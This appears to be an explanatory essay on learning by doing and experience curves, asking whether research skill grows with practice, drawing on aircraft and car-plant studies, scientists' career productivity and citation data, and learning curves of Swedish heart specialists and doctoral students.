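# Learning by doing and experience curves in scientific research

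## What is an experience curve, and can research have one?

Learning by doing is the gain in productivity that comes from doing the work itself, rather than from schooling, separate training or buying better tools. Economists and engineers have studied it mostly in factories, where records of output and labour hours make the gain easy to see. For example, the hundredth aircraft of a given type takes far fewer hours to build than the first. An experience curve shows how the cost or time of making the next unit changes with the number of units the producer has already made. Individuals have such curves too. Jovanovic (1995) dates the formal study of the subject to 1899, when the psychologists Bryan and Harter published a study of people sending and receiving Morse code. After ten months, these people were four or five times as productive as in their first month.

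Whether scientific research also has an experience curve matters to anyone deciding whether to start work on a problem early, because research labour can't be saved for later. A foundation that doubts whether a problem is ripe can invest its money and spend it in ten years, but a researcher who sits out this year can't do two years of work next year. The decision therefore depends partly on whether early work has lasting benefits besides its findings.

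A research project may have two kinds of value. Its direct value is what its findings contribute to solving the problem, and its skill value is what doing the research adds to the researcher's later productivity. Suppose a chemist spends two years on a catalyst that turns out to be useless for the reaction she cared about. The direct value is small, perhaps no more than a warning to others. But she may have become quicker at designing experiments and better at spotting contaminated samples, which will help her if her next project uses those abilities. How much it helps depends on transfer, the share of skill gained on one problem that is still useful on another.

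The case matters in AI safety research, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, because people began that work before the systems that worried them existed. Some of it may prove misdirected, with findings that have little direct value for the problem it was meant to solve. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the word nearsightedness for people's poor view of which work will matter for a distant risk. Nearsightedness lowers the direct value of specific early work, but it does not necessarily lower the skill value as much, or at all.

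### Wright's curve

The best-known result on learning by doing was published in 1936 by T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, Wright plotted cost and its components against the sequence number of the airplane, and found that the falling curve became a straight line when both axes were logarithmic. He had little data even after years of gathering it, with sequence numbers below 150 in one case and below 40 in the other.

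A straight line on logarithmic scales is a power law:

C(x) = C(1)·x^(−b)

Here C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(x) is the cost of the xth, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling x from any starting point multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles, is 1 − 2^(−b).

Engineers usually name a curve by the percentage of the cost that remains after a doubling of cumulative output, so an "80% curve" has a learning rate of 20% and a b of about 0.32. If the first unit takes 100 hours, the second takes 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51.2. The thousandth takes about 11, and the factory has to build another thousand to cut that by a further fifth. Most of the gain in hours comes very early. If research followed the same law, a scientist would double her experience with her second paper, while a colleague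 with forty papers would need forty more to double his.

Comparing learning rates from different studies can be misleading because the rates may describe different kinds of cost. Ahern and Ritschel (2025) explain that Wright's claim was about the cumulative average cost, meaning the average over all units so far, and that the version for the cost of each single unit comes from a later study by Crawford. If the first airplane takes 100 hours, an 80% curve in Wright's sense means that the first two average 80 hours, or 160 in total, so the second takes only 60. The formula above follows Crawford.

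Wright thought workers' growing skill was only part of the cause. Mishina quotes his list, which includes workers' improving proficiency, fewer disruptive changes, set-up time spread over more airplanes, and better tooling that lets less skilled people do the job. Only the first item is learning in the everyday sense. Mishina also observes that the list closely matches Adam Smith's account of the pin factory, in which Smith credited the gains to the division of labour and a market large enough to support it.

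### Arrow on where the learning comes from

The economist Kenneth Arrow brought the idea into the theory of economic growth in 1962. Growth theorists at the time treated technological progress as depending only on time. Arrow objected that trend projections were "basically a confession of ignorance" and gave governments nothing to act on. According to Geanakoplos in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, Arrow reviewed psychologists' theories of learning and concluded that people learn by solving new problems and learn less and less from repeating the same one.

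That conclusion fits badly with Wright's curve, which seems to show that a factory learns by building more of the same thing. Arrow's model avoids this difficulty because, as Levitt, List and Syverson (2012) point out in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, it treats cumulative gross investment rather than cumulative output as the source of experience. Each new generation of machines changes the job, so the people who make and use them face new problems. Still, workers can keep learning from repetition for a long time. Levitt and his co-authors cite the Horndal iron works in Sweden, where output per worker hour rose by about 2% a year over 15 years without new investment.

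On Arrow's argument, research ought to be an unusually good place to learn, because almost every research problem is partly new. A laboratory that runs its fortieth small variation on one experiment is closer to a riveter repeating the same task, and should expect little further skill from it, however many papers it publishes. But novelty also makes it doubtful that lessons carry over from one project to the next. Wright's factory could use what it learned on airplane 50 because airplane 51 was nearly identical. A researcher's fifty-first problem may have only its statistical methods in common with the fiftieth, and the more a project teaches because it is unfamiliar, the less certain it is that the next one will need the same lesson.

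### Learning inside an automobile plant

Wright's graphs don't show who or what had learned. Levitt and his co-authors could investigate this because a large carmaker gave them a year of records from one assembly plant, covering nearly 200,000 cars and several hundred operations on each. The year suited the study because the firm had just redesigned the car, rearranged the assembly line and moved its workers into teams, so the plant was starting almost from scratch, and its layout and tooling did not change after that. They measured defects per car rather than cost because cost depends largely on the speed of the line, which rose and fell with demand.

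The plant averaged around 70 defects per car in mid-August, about 20 eight weeks later, and about 10 by the end of the model year. Each doubling of cumulative output went with an 18.8% fall in defects, close to the 20% rate of the classic aircraft curve. Defects found in independent audits of finished cars also fell by about 70% over the first eight to ten weeks, so the improvement wasn't just workers reporting fewer faults. The improvement followed production. When the economists added a time trend to the equation, it was slightly positive, meaning that for a given amount of production experience, defects rose a little as weeks went by.

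Seven weeks in, the plant opened another shift, staffed by new people who had spent one week watching the original crew. The newcomers started with lower defect rates than the experienced shift had at that moment, and their rates averaged about 5–10% lower over the year. If the learning had stayed with the original workers, the newcomers should have begun at or near 70 defects and worked their way down. Large swings in absenteeism also made only a modest difference to defects, which suggests the same thing. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in the published version of the study, conclude that workers were an important channel for acquiring the knowledge, but that most of it ended up in the plant's organisation and equipment. The economists admit that the newcomers could in principle have absorbed everything in their week of watching, but that would explain only how they could match the old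 shift, not why they did better.

The plant's knowledge carried over less well to new products. During the year it added two variants of the same car, built on the same platform by the same people, and both began with high defect rates. The first started well above the original model's rate at the time, though below the original's own starting rate, and caught up in four weeks. The second, a specialised version of the original model, never caught up, and still had about 16 defects per car over the last twelve weeks, against about 8 for the others. When it launched, defects on the original model also rose by almost 30%, perhaps because the launch drew away the people who fixed problems there. Organisational knowledge therefore passed almost fully to new workers building an existing model, but only partly to existing workers building a new one. Research looks more like launching a variant than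 adding a shift, so we might expect only part of what is learned on one project to carry over to the next.

The economists also let the plant's stock of experience decay in their equation, and the best fit was a loss of 3–7% a week. Without further production, only 3–20% would have remained after a 45-week model year. Allowing for decay barely improved the equation's fit, so the exact rate is not very reliable. If something similar happens in laboratories, skills gained from early work would lose value during any long gap before somebody uses them.

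### Why a falling curve does not prove learning

The automobile plant is a favourable case because its equipment was fixed and the period was short. Most experience curves come from messier data. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) gives three reasons why a neat line on a logarithmic chart may be weak evidence of learning.

Causation can run from cost to output, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, which raises cumulative output. Costs may also fall for reasons unrelated to experience with the product, such as better materials from another industry. Adding a time trend to the equation to account for these other reasons often fails to isolate the effect of experience. Output in most industries grows exponentially, so the logarithm of cumulative output is nearly a straight line in time and is hard to distinguish from the trend.

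A simple model by the economist William Nordhaus, which Lafond and his co-authors reproduce, makes the trap concrete. Let unit cost fall for outside reasons at a rate a per year, and by b for each unit rise in the logarithm of experience. Let demand grow at a rate d per year at constant prices, and let it respond to price with elasticity e, so that a 1% fall in price raises sales by e%. When output grows exponentially, an analyst who plots cost against experience and ignores everything else will measure a slope of

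−(a + b·d) / (a·e + d)

An experience curve can appear even when b is zero and nobody learns anything. If costs fall 5% a year for outside reasons, demand grows 10% a year, and e equals 1, the measured slope is −0.05/0.15, or minus one third. This is the exponent Arrow took from Wright's work on airframes, and it implies a learning rate of about 21%.

To get round this, Lafond and his co-authors studied American military production in the Second World War. Orders depended much more on battlefield need than on price, and production rose sharply, levelled off and then dropped, so it did not simply rise with time. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had fallen steeply by the following spring. Labour hours per car fell more or less continuously throughout, as expected if they depend on the number of cars already built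 and not the rate of production.

In their records of labour hours, experience alone appeared to cut hours by 20% per doubling, which is Wright's figure again. Once they looked at month-to-month changes and allowed for a time trend, the figure shrank to about 14%. They repeated the exercise on two other sets of wartime data, with these results (the falls per doubling are conversions of their coefficients):

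| Wartime data | Series | Fall per doubling of experience, allowing for time | Share of the total fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 152 | about 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of munitions of all kinds | 523 | about 4% | 60% |
| Contract price indices | 7 | about 7% | 54% |

They conclude that experience and outside progress each account for roughly half the fall in cost. The labour-hours result is the most robust of the three. For contract prices, the experience effect disappeared when they let each branch of the War Department have its own time trend, but the estimates were then too imprecise to rule out the original value. They also could not observe research and development for each product, so their measure of experience covers anything that accumulates along with a product's output, and workers' practice is only one possibility.

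Scale is another rival explanation. Boeing's Seattle plant needed 142,837 direct labour hours for each of the first five B-17 bombers of the production version, delivered in September 1941, and 15,316 in August 1944. An ordinary experience-curve fit gives a learning rate of 27.9%. But the plant's monthly output rose from 5 to a peak of 362 over much the same period, and Mishina warns that the effects of output rate and cumulative output are nearly impossible to separate when both rise together. By December 1944, after production was cut back, the plant needed 21,357 hours per airplane despite having more experience than ever, which suggests that scale mattered. Lafond and his co-authors read Mishina as rejecting cumulative output as the source of the gain, and reply that his finding does not hold across their wider data. They also cite work on the Liberty cargo ships in which better data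 on equipment explained much of the gain that earlier economists had credited to learning.

Research has versions of all these problems. A scientist whose early papers succeed gets grants and students, which lead to more papers, so success raises cumulative output just as a falling price raises sales. Computers and instruments improve for everybody, regardless of what a particular laboratory has learned. Large groups can divide their labour. Mishina notes that some economists use elapsed time as a measure of experience, and suggests calling the result "learning by thinking". In an airplane factory, a time trend is mainly something to remove from the analysis, but in research some of it may be the learning under study, since people keep thinking about a problem even when they are producing nothing countable.

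### Persons, teams and fields

Research could show an experience curve at three levels. For a single person, the clearest evidence comes from laboratory tasks such as rolling cigars or reading upside-down text, where, as Lafond and his co-authors remark, the experimenter controls the practice and the direction of causation is clear. Evidence from scientists' careers is harder to interpret. Their output is usually measured by papers and citations, but their age, seniority and funding all tend to rise along with their number of papers. Less productive scientists also tend to leave (selective attrition), which raises the average of those who remain.

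A team can learn in ways that none of its members does, because it can keep its protocols, software and shared habits while people come and go, as the automobile plant did. Its performance might be measured by papers or patents per member, or by the time it takes to get a standard experiment working. The last measure is closest to Wright's labour hours, but outsiders can rarely obtain it. Experience is also hard to measure. According to the chapter *Inside the Learning Curve* (2011), studies of organisations have used cumulative volume, calendar time and maximum volume. For a laboratory, these would be something like the total number of papers it has produced, the years since it opened, and its highest output in any one year. A laboratory that had shrunk from forty people to five would still look experienced on all three.

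For a whole field, the natural measure is research effort per result, where results might be newly approved drugs or improvements in a technology. The comparison with aircraft is weakest at this level. Boeing froze the basic design of the B-17 before mass production began, so the last bomber was much the same as the first, and a fall in hours per bomber showed that production had become more efficient. Discoveries differ from one another, so a field may become more skilled every year while its effort per result rises, if the remaining results are harder to get than the earlier ones.

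## Do scientists do more or better work as their careers go on?

Scientists who learn by doing should accomplish more in a year as their careers go on, and publication records seem the natural place to check. In 1953 the psychologist Harvey Lehman pooled the contributions of scientists, composers, artists and writers and found that they "rise rapidly in early maturity and then decline slowly" (quoted in Sunahara, Perc and Ribeiro, 2023, *Universal productivity patterns in research careers*). If this pattern is right, experience helps for a few years, and then something else outweighs it.

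Lehman's curve was an average of different people at each age. In 1991 the economists Sharon Levin and Paula Stephan partly avoided this problem by following the same scientists over time. According to *Publish or Perish* (Yu, Marschke and colleagues, 2023), they took several waves of the Survey of Doctorate Recipients, an American survey that questions the same people repeatedly, and counted publications in six subfields of physics and earth science. Output rose with age and then fell in every subfield except particle physics.

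This result fits the usual economic view of skill. People build skill by working, the skill gradually declines, and they have less reason to renew it as retirement gets closer, so output should rise and later fall. But Levin and Stephan measured only the number of papers and did not adjust for scientists' move from doing experiments to running a laboratory.

### Few careers look like the average

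An average career curve may match few individual careers. If one scientist's output rises for thirty years while another's falls at the same rate, their average is flat. In 2017, Way and co-authors tested Lehman's picture of early growth followed by slow decline on the individual careers of more than two thousand computer science faculty in the United States and Canada, fitting each career with two joined straight lines. According to Sunahara and his colleagues, only 20% of the careers followed that pattern, and almost half simply rose, fell or stayed level throughout. Two straight lines can't capture a career with several peaks, though, and computer science may not be typical.

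Sunahara and colleagues therefore derived the shapes from the data. They studied 8,493 Brazilian researchers in 56 disciplines, all at least ten years past their doctorates and holders of a national fellowship for high-quality research. They counted each person's papers per year, adjusted for the growth of publishing in each discipline, and rescaled the counts to show how far each year was above or below the researcher's own average. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar careers.

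Of the careers, 39% had a single peak and 35% rose. The rest fell, stayed level, dipped and recovered, or had more than one peak. Fewer than 5% strictly matched Lehman's description, with a peak about six years after the doctorate. Most single-peaked careers peaked around year twelve.

Among researchers 10 to 14 years past the doctorate, 45% had rising careers and 27% had a single peak, compared with 19% and 65% among those more than 24 years past it. Either careers had changed between generations, or the junior researchers had not reached their peaks yet. To find out, the researchers examined the first 14 years of the senior careers. Almost half of the seniors who ended up with a single peak had looked like steady risers at that stage, and only 9% of the early risers were still rising over the full career. A rising record early in a scientist's career is therefore a poor predictor of how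 the rest of it will go.

Everyone in the Brazilian sample held the fellowship in 2017, so none of them had given up research. Hiring committees and funders favour people who publish a lot, and Sunahara and his colleagues think this may be one reason why output rises in so many of the early careers.

### How departures hide a decline

Selective attrition can make a group look as if it is improving when none of its members is. In an invented example, a hundred scientists start out together. Fifty are strong, and their papers average 50 citations each. The other fifty are weaker, and their papers average 20, so the average for the whole group is 35. Twenty years later everyone's papers receive a fifth fewer citations, so the strong scientists average 40 and the weaker ones 16. By then forty of the weaker scientists have left. The sixty who remain average 36, which is higher than the group's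 original average even though each of them has declined.

Yu and colleagues looked for this effect in 5.6 million biomedical articles from 1980 to 2009. They measured experience in years since a scientist's first publication, and quality mainly by the citations each article received, adjusted for average differences between years and subfields. In biomedicine, the first author usually carries out the work and writes it up, and the last author runs the laboratory.

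They estimated the effect of experience twice. One version compares all authors with one another. The other adds a constant for every person in each role, known as a fixed effect, so that it compares a scientist in a given role only with the same scientist in that role at another time. For last authors the two versions look like this, in citations per article above or below what the most experienced group (31–40 years) receives:

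| Last author's experience | Comparing different scientists | Comparing each scientist with himself or herself |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 years | +1.5 | +14.1 |
| 6–10 years | +2.7 | +9.8 |
| 11–15 years | +3.7 | +6.7 |
| 16–20 years | +3.0 | +4.0 |
| 21–25 years | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| 26–30 years | +2.0 | +2.3 |

The middle column has a shallow hump like those in earlier studies. The right-hand column has no hump, and citations fall through almost the whole career. The gap between the newest and the most experienced is even wider for first authors, at about 19 citations, compared with an average of 29.5 for all articles. The columns differ because of the personal constants. Among last authors who were still publishing, the average constant was 8 citations below the mean at one to five years of experience and 3 above it by the end of the career.

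Yu and her colleagues also checked this by keeping only articles whose last authors had careers of at least 20 years. With most of the early leavers gone, the hump disappeared even without the personal constants. When they analysed 289 subfields separately, first authors' citations peaked with their first publications in 95% of them. Selective attrition may also explain an old disagreement. Studies of Nobel laureates tend to find earlier peaks than studies of ordinary scientists, perhaps because few laureates drop out.

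### Is it a loss of skill?

Falling citations need not mean that a scientist is getting worse at research, and Yu and her colleagues include a simple model that shows why. Suppose the quality of a paper is the sum of what its senior and junior authors contribute. A strong scientist starts out working under another strong scientist, because only strong ones survive to run laboratories. Later she supervises juniors, of whom only a share p are strong. If a strong junior contributes a_H and a weak one a_L, the average quality of her papers falls between the two stages by

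(1 − p)·(a_H − a_L)

even if her own ability hasn't changed. She also has to spread her effort over more papers.

The data give some reason to think this explanation is incomplete. The estimates allow for how good each first author is, and adding the number of papers a scientist produces at each stage does not change the slope. The decline is also steeper for first authors, who don't run the laboratory, although scientists who are still first authors after 30 years are rare. Older authors drew on fewer new and important concepts and cited older papers. The average was 0.33 new concepts per article, and the least experienced last authors used about 0.24 more than the most experienced. But these choices explain little of the decline in citations, most of which remained when Yu and her colleagues allowed for them.

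The number of papers a scientist publishes, by contrast, peaks 21 to 25 years after the first publication, when output over five years is about 1.7 papers higher than at the start and 1.2 higher than at the end. As with Boeing's growing bomber plant, the rise may come from a larger operation rather than from learning. Papers as first author decline throughout the career, while papers as middle or last author rise and then fall. A scientist who has gone from working alone at a bench to supervising six people will publish more even if she has learned nothing.

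### Luck and the factor Q

Sinatra and co-authors reached a different conclusion in 2016, finding that a scientist's most cited paper could come at any time in their career. Yu and her colleagues describe the study's main sample as physicists who had published for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers and at least one every five years. The timing was also random in samples of chemists, ecologists, economists, neuroscientists and cognitive psychologists.

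To explain this, Sinatra and co-authors treated a paper's impact as the product of a personal factor and luck:

c = Q·p

Here c is the number of citations a paper receives, Q is a factor that differs between scientists but stays constant over each one's career, and p is luck, which the model draws afresh for each paper regardless of the author's age. If Q never changes, every paper a scientist writes has the same chance of being her best. Someone who writes 10 papers in her first decade, 20 in her second and 10 in her third has a 50% chance that the best one falls in the second decade, because half of her papers do. Great work can therefore cluster at certain ages without any change in talent, which is another possible explanation for Lehman's curve.

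A constant Q doesn't rule out learning, because Q describes only citations per paper. A scientist who learns to finish a project in one year instead of two will have the same Q and twice as many papers. She may also use her growing skill to take on harder problems, whose results attract no more citations than the easy ones did. Citations depend partly on competition, too. A physicist with 20 years' practice competes for attention with newcomers who trained on methods that didn't exist when she was a student, so she may become more skilled without her papers being cited more.

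Q could easily rise too slowly for anyone to notice in a single career. Suppose, for illustration, that luck typically multiplies or divides a paper's citations by about 2.7, and that a scientist's Q is 20% higher in her last twenty papers than in her first twenty. On a logarithmic scale the improvement is 0.18, but the standard error of the difference between the two sets of papers is 0.32, so the improvement is too small to detect from her record alone. Across a thousand such scientists, the standard error falls to 0.01 and the improvement would be easy to detect. A constant Q in large samples is therefore evidence against a general rise in citations per paper, at least among scientists who stay in research.

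The results on biomedical scientists suggest that Q may even fall. Yu and her colleagues found that a scientist's best paper in each five-year period receives about the same number of citations for much of the career, then fewer near the end. But the number of papers rises for two decades, and if Q were constant, the best paper's citations should rise too. Since they don't, the typical paper is probably getting weaker.

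Luck could also produce that decline with no change in skill. Suppose scientists have equal and constant ability, and each paper has an even chance of receiving 10 or 50 citations. If universities keep only those whose first paper receives 50, the survivors' later papers will average 30. Comparing scientists only with themselves doesn't remove this effect, because early luck kept them in the profession. This could account for some of the measured decline, though it less obviously explains why older authors use fewer new concepts.

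### Age, experience and generation

A change over a scientist's career could come from age, from experience (years spent doing research), or from cohort, the generation in which the scientist started. The calendar year matters too, since publishing and citing habits change. Researchers can't fully separate these influences, because anyone's experience equals the current year minus the starting year. Suppose output depends on all three in a straight line:

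output = α·experience + β·year + γ·starting year

A scientist's experience always equals the current year minus the year they started. Adding any number k to the coefficients on experience (α) and starting year (γ) while subtracting it from the coefficient on current year (β) therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. This means the data can't show whether output rises by 2% a year because scientists gain experience or because everyone publishes more each year. Researchers can estimate how the curve bends, but its overall slope depends on an assumption.

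Yu and her colleagues deal with this by removing the average for each year and subfield before estimating the effect of experience. They acknowledge that this may attribute some of the effect of experience to the calendar year. Using a linear time trend instead of the yearly averages gave comparable results, but that method also attributes the trend to time before estimating the effect of experience. The adjustment in the Brazilian study has a similar weakness. Its scientists were, on average, less experienced in 1995 than in 2015, so some of the growth that Sunahara and his colleagues removed as publication inflation may have come from the scientists' growing experience.

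Jelnov and Weiss (2020), in *Influence in Economics and Aging*, tried to separate age from experience. They followed 1,380 leading economists through 89 monthly rankings by RePEc, a volunteer-run database of economics research, between 2012 and 2019, and found both the birth year and the doctorate year for 1,001 of them. An economist's ranking was strongly related to experience, and was best about 30 years after the doctorate, but had almost no relationship with age. Nobel laureates followed the same pattern. Since age and experience increase together, the comparison relies on economists who finished their doctorates at different ages.

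The RePEc ranking, however, measures influence rather than current productivity. It combines 37 indexes, including total works, citations, downloads and students, and many of these keep growing even if the economist does nothing new. Jelnov and Weiss give the example of Gary Becker, who published his most cited papers in his mid-40s but whose citations took off only in his 60s. They also restricted the sample to economists who stayed in the top 5% throughout, which excludes anyone whose influence collapsed. The result is evidence against the idea that age alone lowers a leading economist's standing, but it doesn't show that economists with 30 years of experience do better research than those with ten.

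Experience appears to reduce output in one study of cancer research. In *Strategic Interactions in Science and Technology Networks*, Balzer and Benlahlou (2026) analysed 947 inventors of cancer-related technologies, linked by joint patents, and weighted each inventor's patents by a text-based measure of how much of a breakthrough they were. Inventors with a stronger past record produced more in 2006–2009, but among those with equal records, inventors who had been patenting longer produced less. A parallel analysis of about a thousand cancer scientists found the same pattern. The direction of the effect is clearer than its size because the paper describes its measures inconsistently. The text refers to past novelty and decades of seniority, while the notes to the inventors' results table refer to past citations and years.

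The model compares inventors whose past records are equal. If one took 5 years to build that record and another took 20, the faster one will probably produce more in the next few years too. We would therefore expect a negative effect of experience if inventors simply differed in speed and nobody's speed ever changed, so the effect doesn't show that experience made these inventors worse.

### New combinations and overturned ideas

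Scientists' work becomes more novel but less disruptive in the years after their first publication, according to a study in *Science* by Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin and Lingfei Wu of the University of Pittsburgh and James Evans of the University of Chicago. Novelty here means linking ideas that nobody had connected before, and disruption means replacing established ideas. The study covered 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020, each with at least three papers according to ERR Novaator's *Analüüs*, an Estonian report. Several outlets reported the decline in disruption in 2026, including Nautilus in *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time*.

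The team measured disruption from citations. For a given paper, let a be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only the references. The index is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

If 50 later papers cite only a given paper, 30 cite both it and its references, and 20 cite only its references, its disruption score, D, is 0.2. A value near 1 suggests that the paper has replaced the work it built on. Among 64,385 scientists with careers of 40 years or more, the chance of producing a paper in the most disruptive tenth fell sharply with career age in every field.

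Cui and his co-authors connect this with nostalgia. Scientists most often cite papers that appeared about two years before their own first publication, and their references get older as their careers advance. Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative* reports that after the United States ended mandatory retirement at 70 for academics in 1994, the papers cited by American scholars grew older relative to those cited by British scholars, who had to retire at 65 until 2011. Evans also sees a social cause. In the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, he compares established scholars to ageing musicians whose fans want to hear the old hits.

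*The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) argues that the results show only that younger researchers have different referencing habits. This objection is reasonable because the index depends on who else cites a paper's references. A scientist who cites famous older work will tend to score lower than one who cites obscure recent work, even if their findings are equally original. In *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025), a separate team recalculated the trend with several other citation indices, which also fell with academic age. Those indices depend on citations too, so they do not answer the objection.

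The opposite movements of novelty and disruption over a career fit a broader pattern across papers. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) examined 41 million papers and found that those drawing on more novel combinations of sources tend to be less disruptive. It attributes this to a tension between two ways of innovating, not to differences between scientists. An older scientist may therefore have moved from one kind of contribution to the other without losing any ability. Accumulated knowledge should also help most with combining distant ideas.

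*The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) reports that researchers who keep moving between fields stay innovative throughout their careers, while specialists show the usual decline. That is roughly what Arrow's view of learning would predict. But more inventive scientists may be more inclined to move, so moving may not be what keeps them innovative.

An international team offered a more favourable picture of late careers in October 2026, according to 王 (2026), *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”*. The team studied over 11 million papers and about 206,000 scientists with careers of more than 40 years. The chance of writing a highly disruptive paper fell with experience, as in earlier studies. But the chance of writing one that later work did not displace rose from about 1% at the start of a career to about 2.2% after 40 years. The team suggests that established scientists attract more citations, press attention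 and funding, which would help their papers last. Kenneth Huang of the National University of Singapore cautions against concluding that senior scientists are more innovative overall. Balazs Aczel of Eötvös Loránd University points out that a young researcher with a disruptive idea may invite a senior colleague to sign the paper, so it's impossible to tell from the records whose idea it was.

### Papers per year are not hours per paper

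Wright had the labour hours for each airplane, but career records give only papers per year, and the hours a scientist spends on research change a great deal over a career. Sunahara and his colleagues list administration, parenthood and the weaker pressure on people with secure reputations among the likely reasons for late declines. Suppose a scientist publishes four papers a year from 2,000 hours of research, and twenty years later publishes three a year from 1,000 hours. Her output has dropped by a quarter, but the time she needs for each paper has dropped from 500 hours to about 333. That is a large gain in skill, but her publication list shows only the drop in output.

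Papers also aren't a standard product. A scientist's late papers may answer harder questions than her early ones, or the field may have run out of easy questions and everyone in it may now need more knowledge. To detect learning, researchers need people who do much the same task many times, with results that others can check and a record of the effort involved. Physicians who treat many similar patients come closer to this than scientists who write many different papers.

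## Does practice itself improve research skill?

The best-measured learning curve in a skilled profession comes from Swedish heart specialists. Lundborg, James and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-by-Doing and Productivity Growth among High-Skilled Workers*, followed about 110 physicians from their first percutaneous coronary intervention, the most common treatment for a heart attack. The physician threads a thin tube through an artery in the arm or thigh, finds the blockage with dye and X-rays, opens it with a small balloon, and usually leaves a metal mesh stent to keep the artery open. A national register links every treatment to the physician and to the patient's later health.

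Register data show that during the day hospitals give experienced physicians the sickest patients, so comparing them directly with beginners would understate the effect of practice. But at night and on weekends and holidays, a single physician is on duty and treats whoever arrives, and the researchers found no link during these shifts between a physician's experience and the patient's predicted risk of dying. They therefore estimated the learning curve from 8,565 on-call treatments of the most serious kind of heart attack.

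The researchers also looked for selective attrition. Physicians with poor results in their first two years went on to perform about as many treatments as the others, and the gain in speed was similar when they compared each physician only with his or her own record.

### A thousand treatments

The main measure of proficiency was X-ray time, because physicians use X-rays throughout the procedure and any difficulty means using them for longer. Physicians who had done more than 1,000 treatments needed about three minutes less X-ray time than those who had done 250 or fewer, or 21% less. Physicians improved fastest over their first 600 treatments and stopped improving after about 1,000, which takes seven or eight years at the usual pace. Lundborg and colleagues cite studies in which New York taxi drivers stopped improving after a couple of months and windshield fitters after eight months.

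Each doubling of experience cut X-ray time by 7.3%, less than half the rate at which defects fell in the car plant. But the physicians had already qualified as cardiologists and spent two years as apprentices to experienced operators, so their fastest learning probably came before the first treatment in the data.

Patients' outcomes improved over a much shorter period than physicians' speed. Across all patients, the physician's experience had no detectable effect on complications, deaths or new heart attacks. But among the half of patients at higher risk, the chance of dying or having another heart attack within a year fell by about 40% between a physician's first and 150th treatment, then levelled off. This result is less secure than the one for speed because it comes from splitting the patients by risk and looking only at early treatments, and the trend was statistically significant over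 the first 100 treatments but not over the first 250. Earlier medical studies had found that patients' results improve only over a physician's first few dozen cases, which makes an early effect more believable.

The researchers could also use the records to study judgement separately from manual skill. Physicians with more than 1,000 treatments repaired about 8% more artery segments than beginners. The increase occurred only in patients with several narrowed arteries, for whom the fuller treatment has done better in clinical trials, so it seems to reflect better judgement and not just a preference for bigger operations.

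Manual skill and judgement responded to different things. Physicians became faster if they had often worked on the same days as very experienced colleagues, but their decisions about how much to treat did not change. Physicians who had performed more than 250 treatments in the past year were also 2.6 minutes faster than others with the same total experience, but their decisions were again no different. Lundborg and colleagues conclude that fine manual skill fades without use and that judgement lasts. Their only evidence that judgement lasts is that they did not detect any fading.

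Physicians learned more from difficult cases than from easy ones, as one would expect from Arrow's argument. Those who had treated over 500 high-risk patients were a further 2.4 minutes faster than colleagues with the same total experience.

### What a researcher could learn, and how soon

Scientists, like physicians, learn some manual skills. A biologist learns to grow cells without contaminating them, and a physicist learns to align a laser. Feedback on these techniques is quick and clear, because a contaminated culture is cloudy the next morning and a misaligned beam misses the detector.

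Experimental judgement, such as knowing which controls an experiment needs and when to distrust a surprising result, takes longer to check. A scientist may discover a mistake weeks or months later, when a repeat of the experiment fails or a colleague spots the flaw. The choice of problem is even harder to check, since a scientist may wait ten years to learn whether a question was worth asking. Even then the lesson is unclear, because the project may have succeeded or failed by luck.

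Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice or personal contact and find hard to write down. A protocol may say to mix a solution gently, but a student has to see or feel how gently. In interviews for *Biomedical Ph.D. Students Enrolled in Two Elite Universities in the United Kingdom*, which also covered students in the United States, 26 of 32 students said they had acquired the technical knowledge for their experiments mainly from more senior students or postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after the doctorate).

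### Scoring doctoral students

Few studies measure research skill directly rather than through papers or citations. Feldon, Litson and colleagues did so in *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development*. They followed 336 American doctoral students in the biological sciences, collected a sample of each student's research writing every year, and scored it against a fixed set of criteria. The scores reflect how well a student can frame a question, plan a study and draw conclusions on paper. They therefore come closest to measuring experimental judgement, and don't measure manual skill in the lab or the ability to pick important problems.

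These students were all practising research, but their skills grew at different rates, and the people around them seemed to matter. According to Wayne State University's *Study finds postdoc mentors have more impact on student development*, students were 4.5 times as likely to show yearly growth in skill when advanced graduate students joined in laboratory discussions, and five times as likely when postdocs did. The laboratory and mentoring activities of laboratory heads, who are usually the students' official mentors, did not significantly predict growth.

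These multiples may sound larger than the effect is. Researchers often report such results as odds ratios, and if these are odds ratios, a student with a 50% chance of improving in a quiet laboratory would have an 82% chance in one where senior students speak up. That would still be a large difference, but nobody assigned the students to laboratories at random. Laboratories with talkative postdocs may also have better equipment or attract stronger students, and the head of the laboratory chooses the postdocs.

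Short courses seem to improve research skill less than daily work does. One publication from the same research project, listed in ECR Hub's *Progressions of Skill Development in Biology Doctorates*, reports null effects of boot camps and other short training for doctoral students in the life sciences. The Swedish physicians learned faster beside experienced colleagues. Together, these findings suggest that practice teaches more when someone skilled is nearby to copy and to point out mistakes.

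### Learning from rejected applications

Scientists rarely repeat the same experiment hundreds of times, but many apply for grants repeatedly. Each application gets a decision, so grant records come closer than publication lists to showing repeated practice with feedback. In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied all 776,721 applications made between 1985 and 2015 for the R01, the standard research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They ran the same analysis on start-up companies and terrorist attacks.

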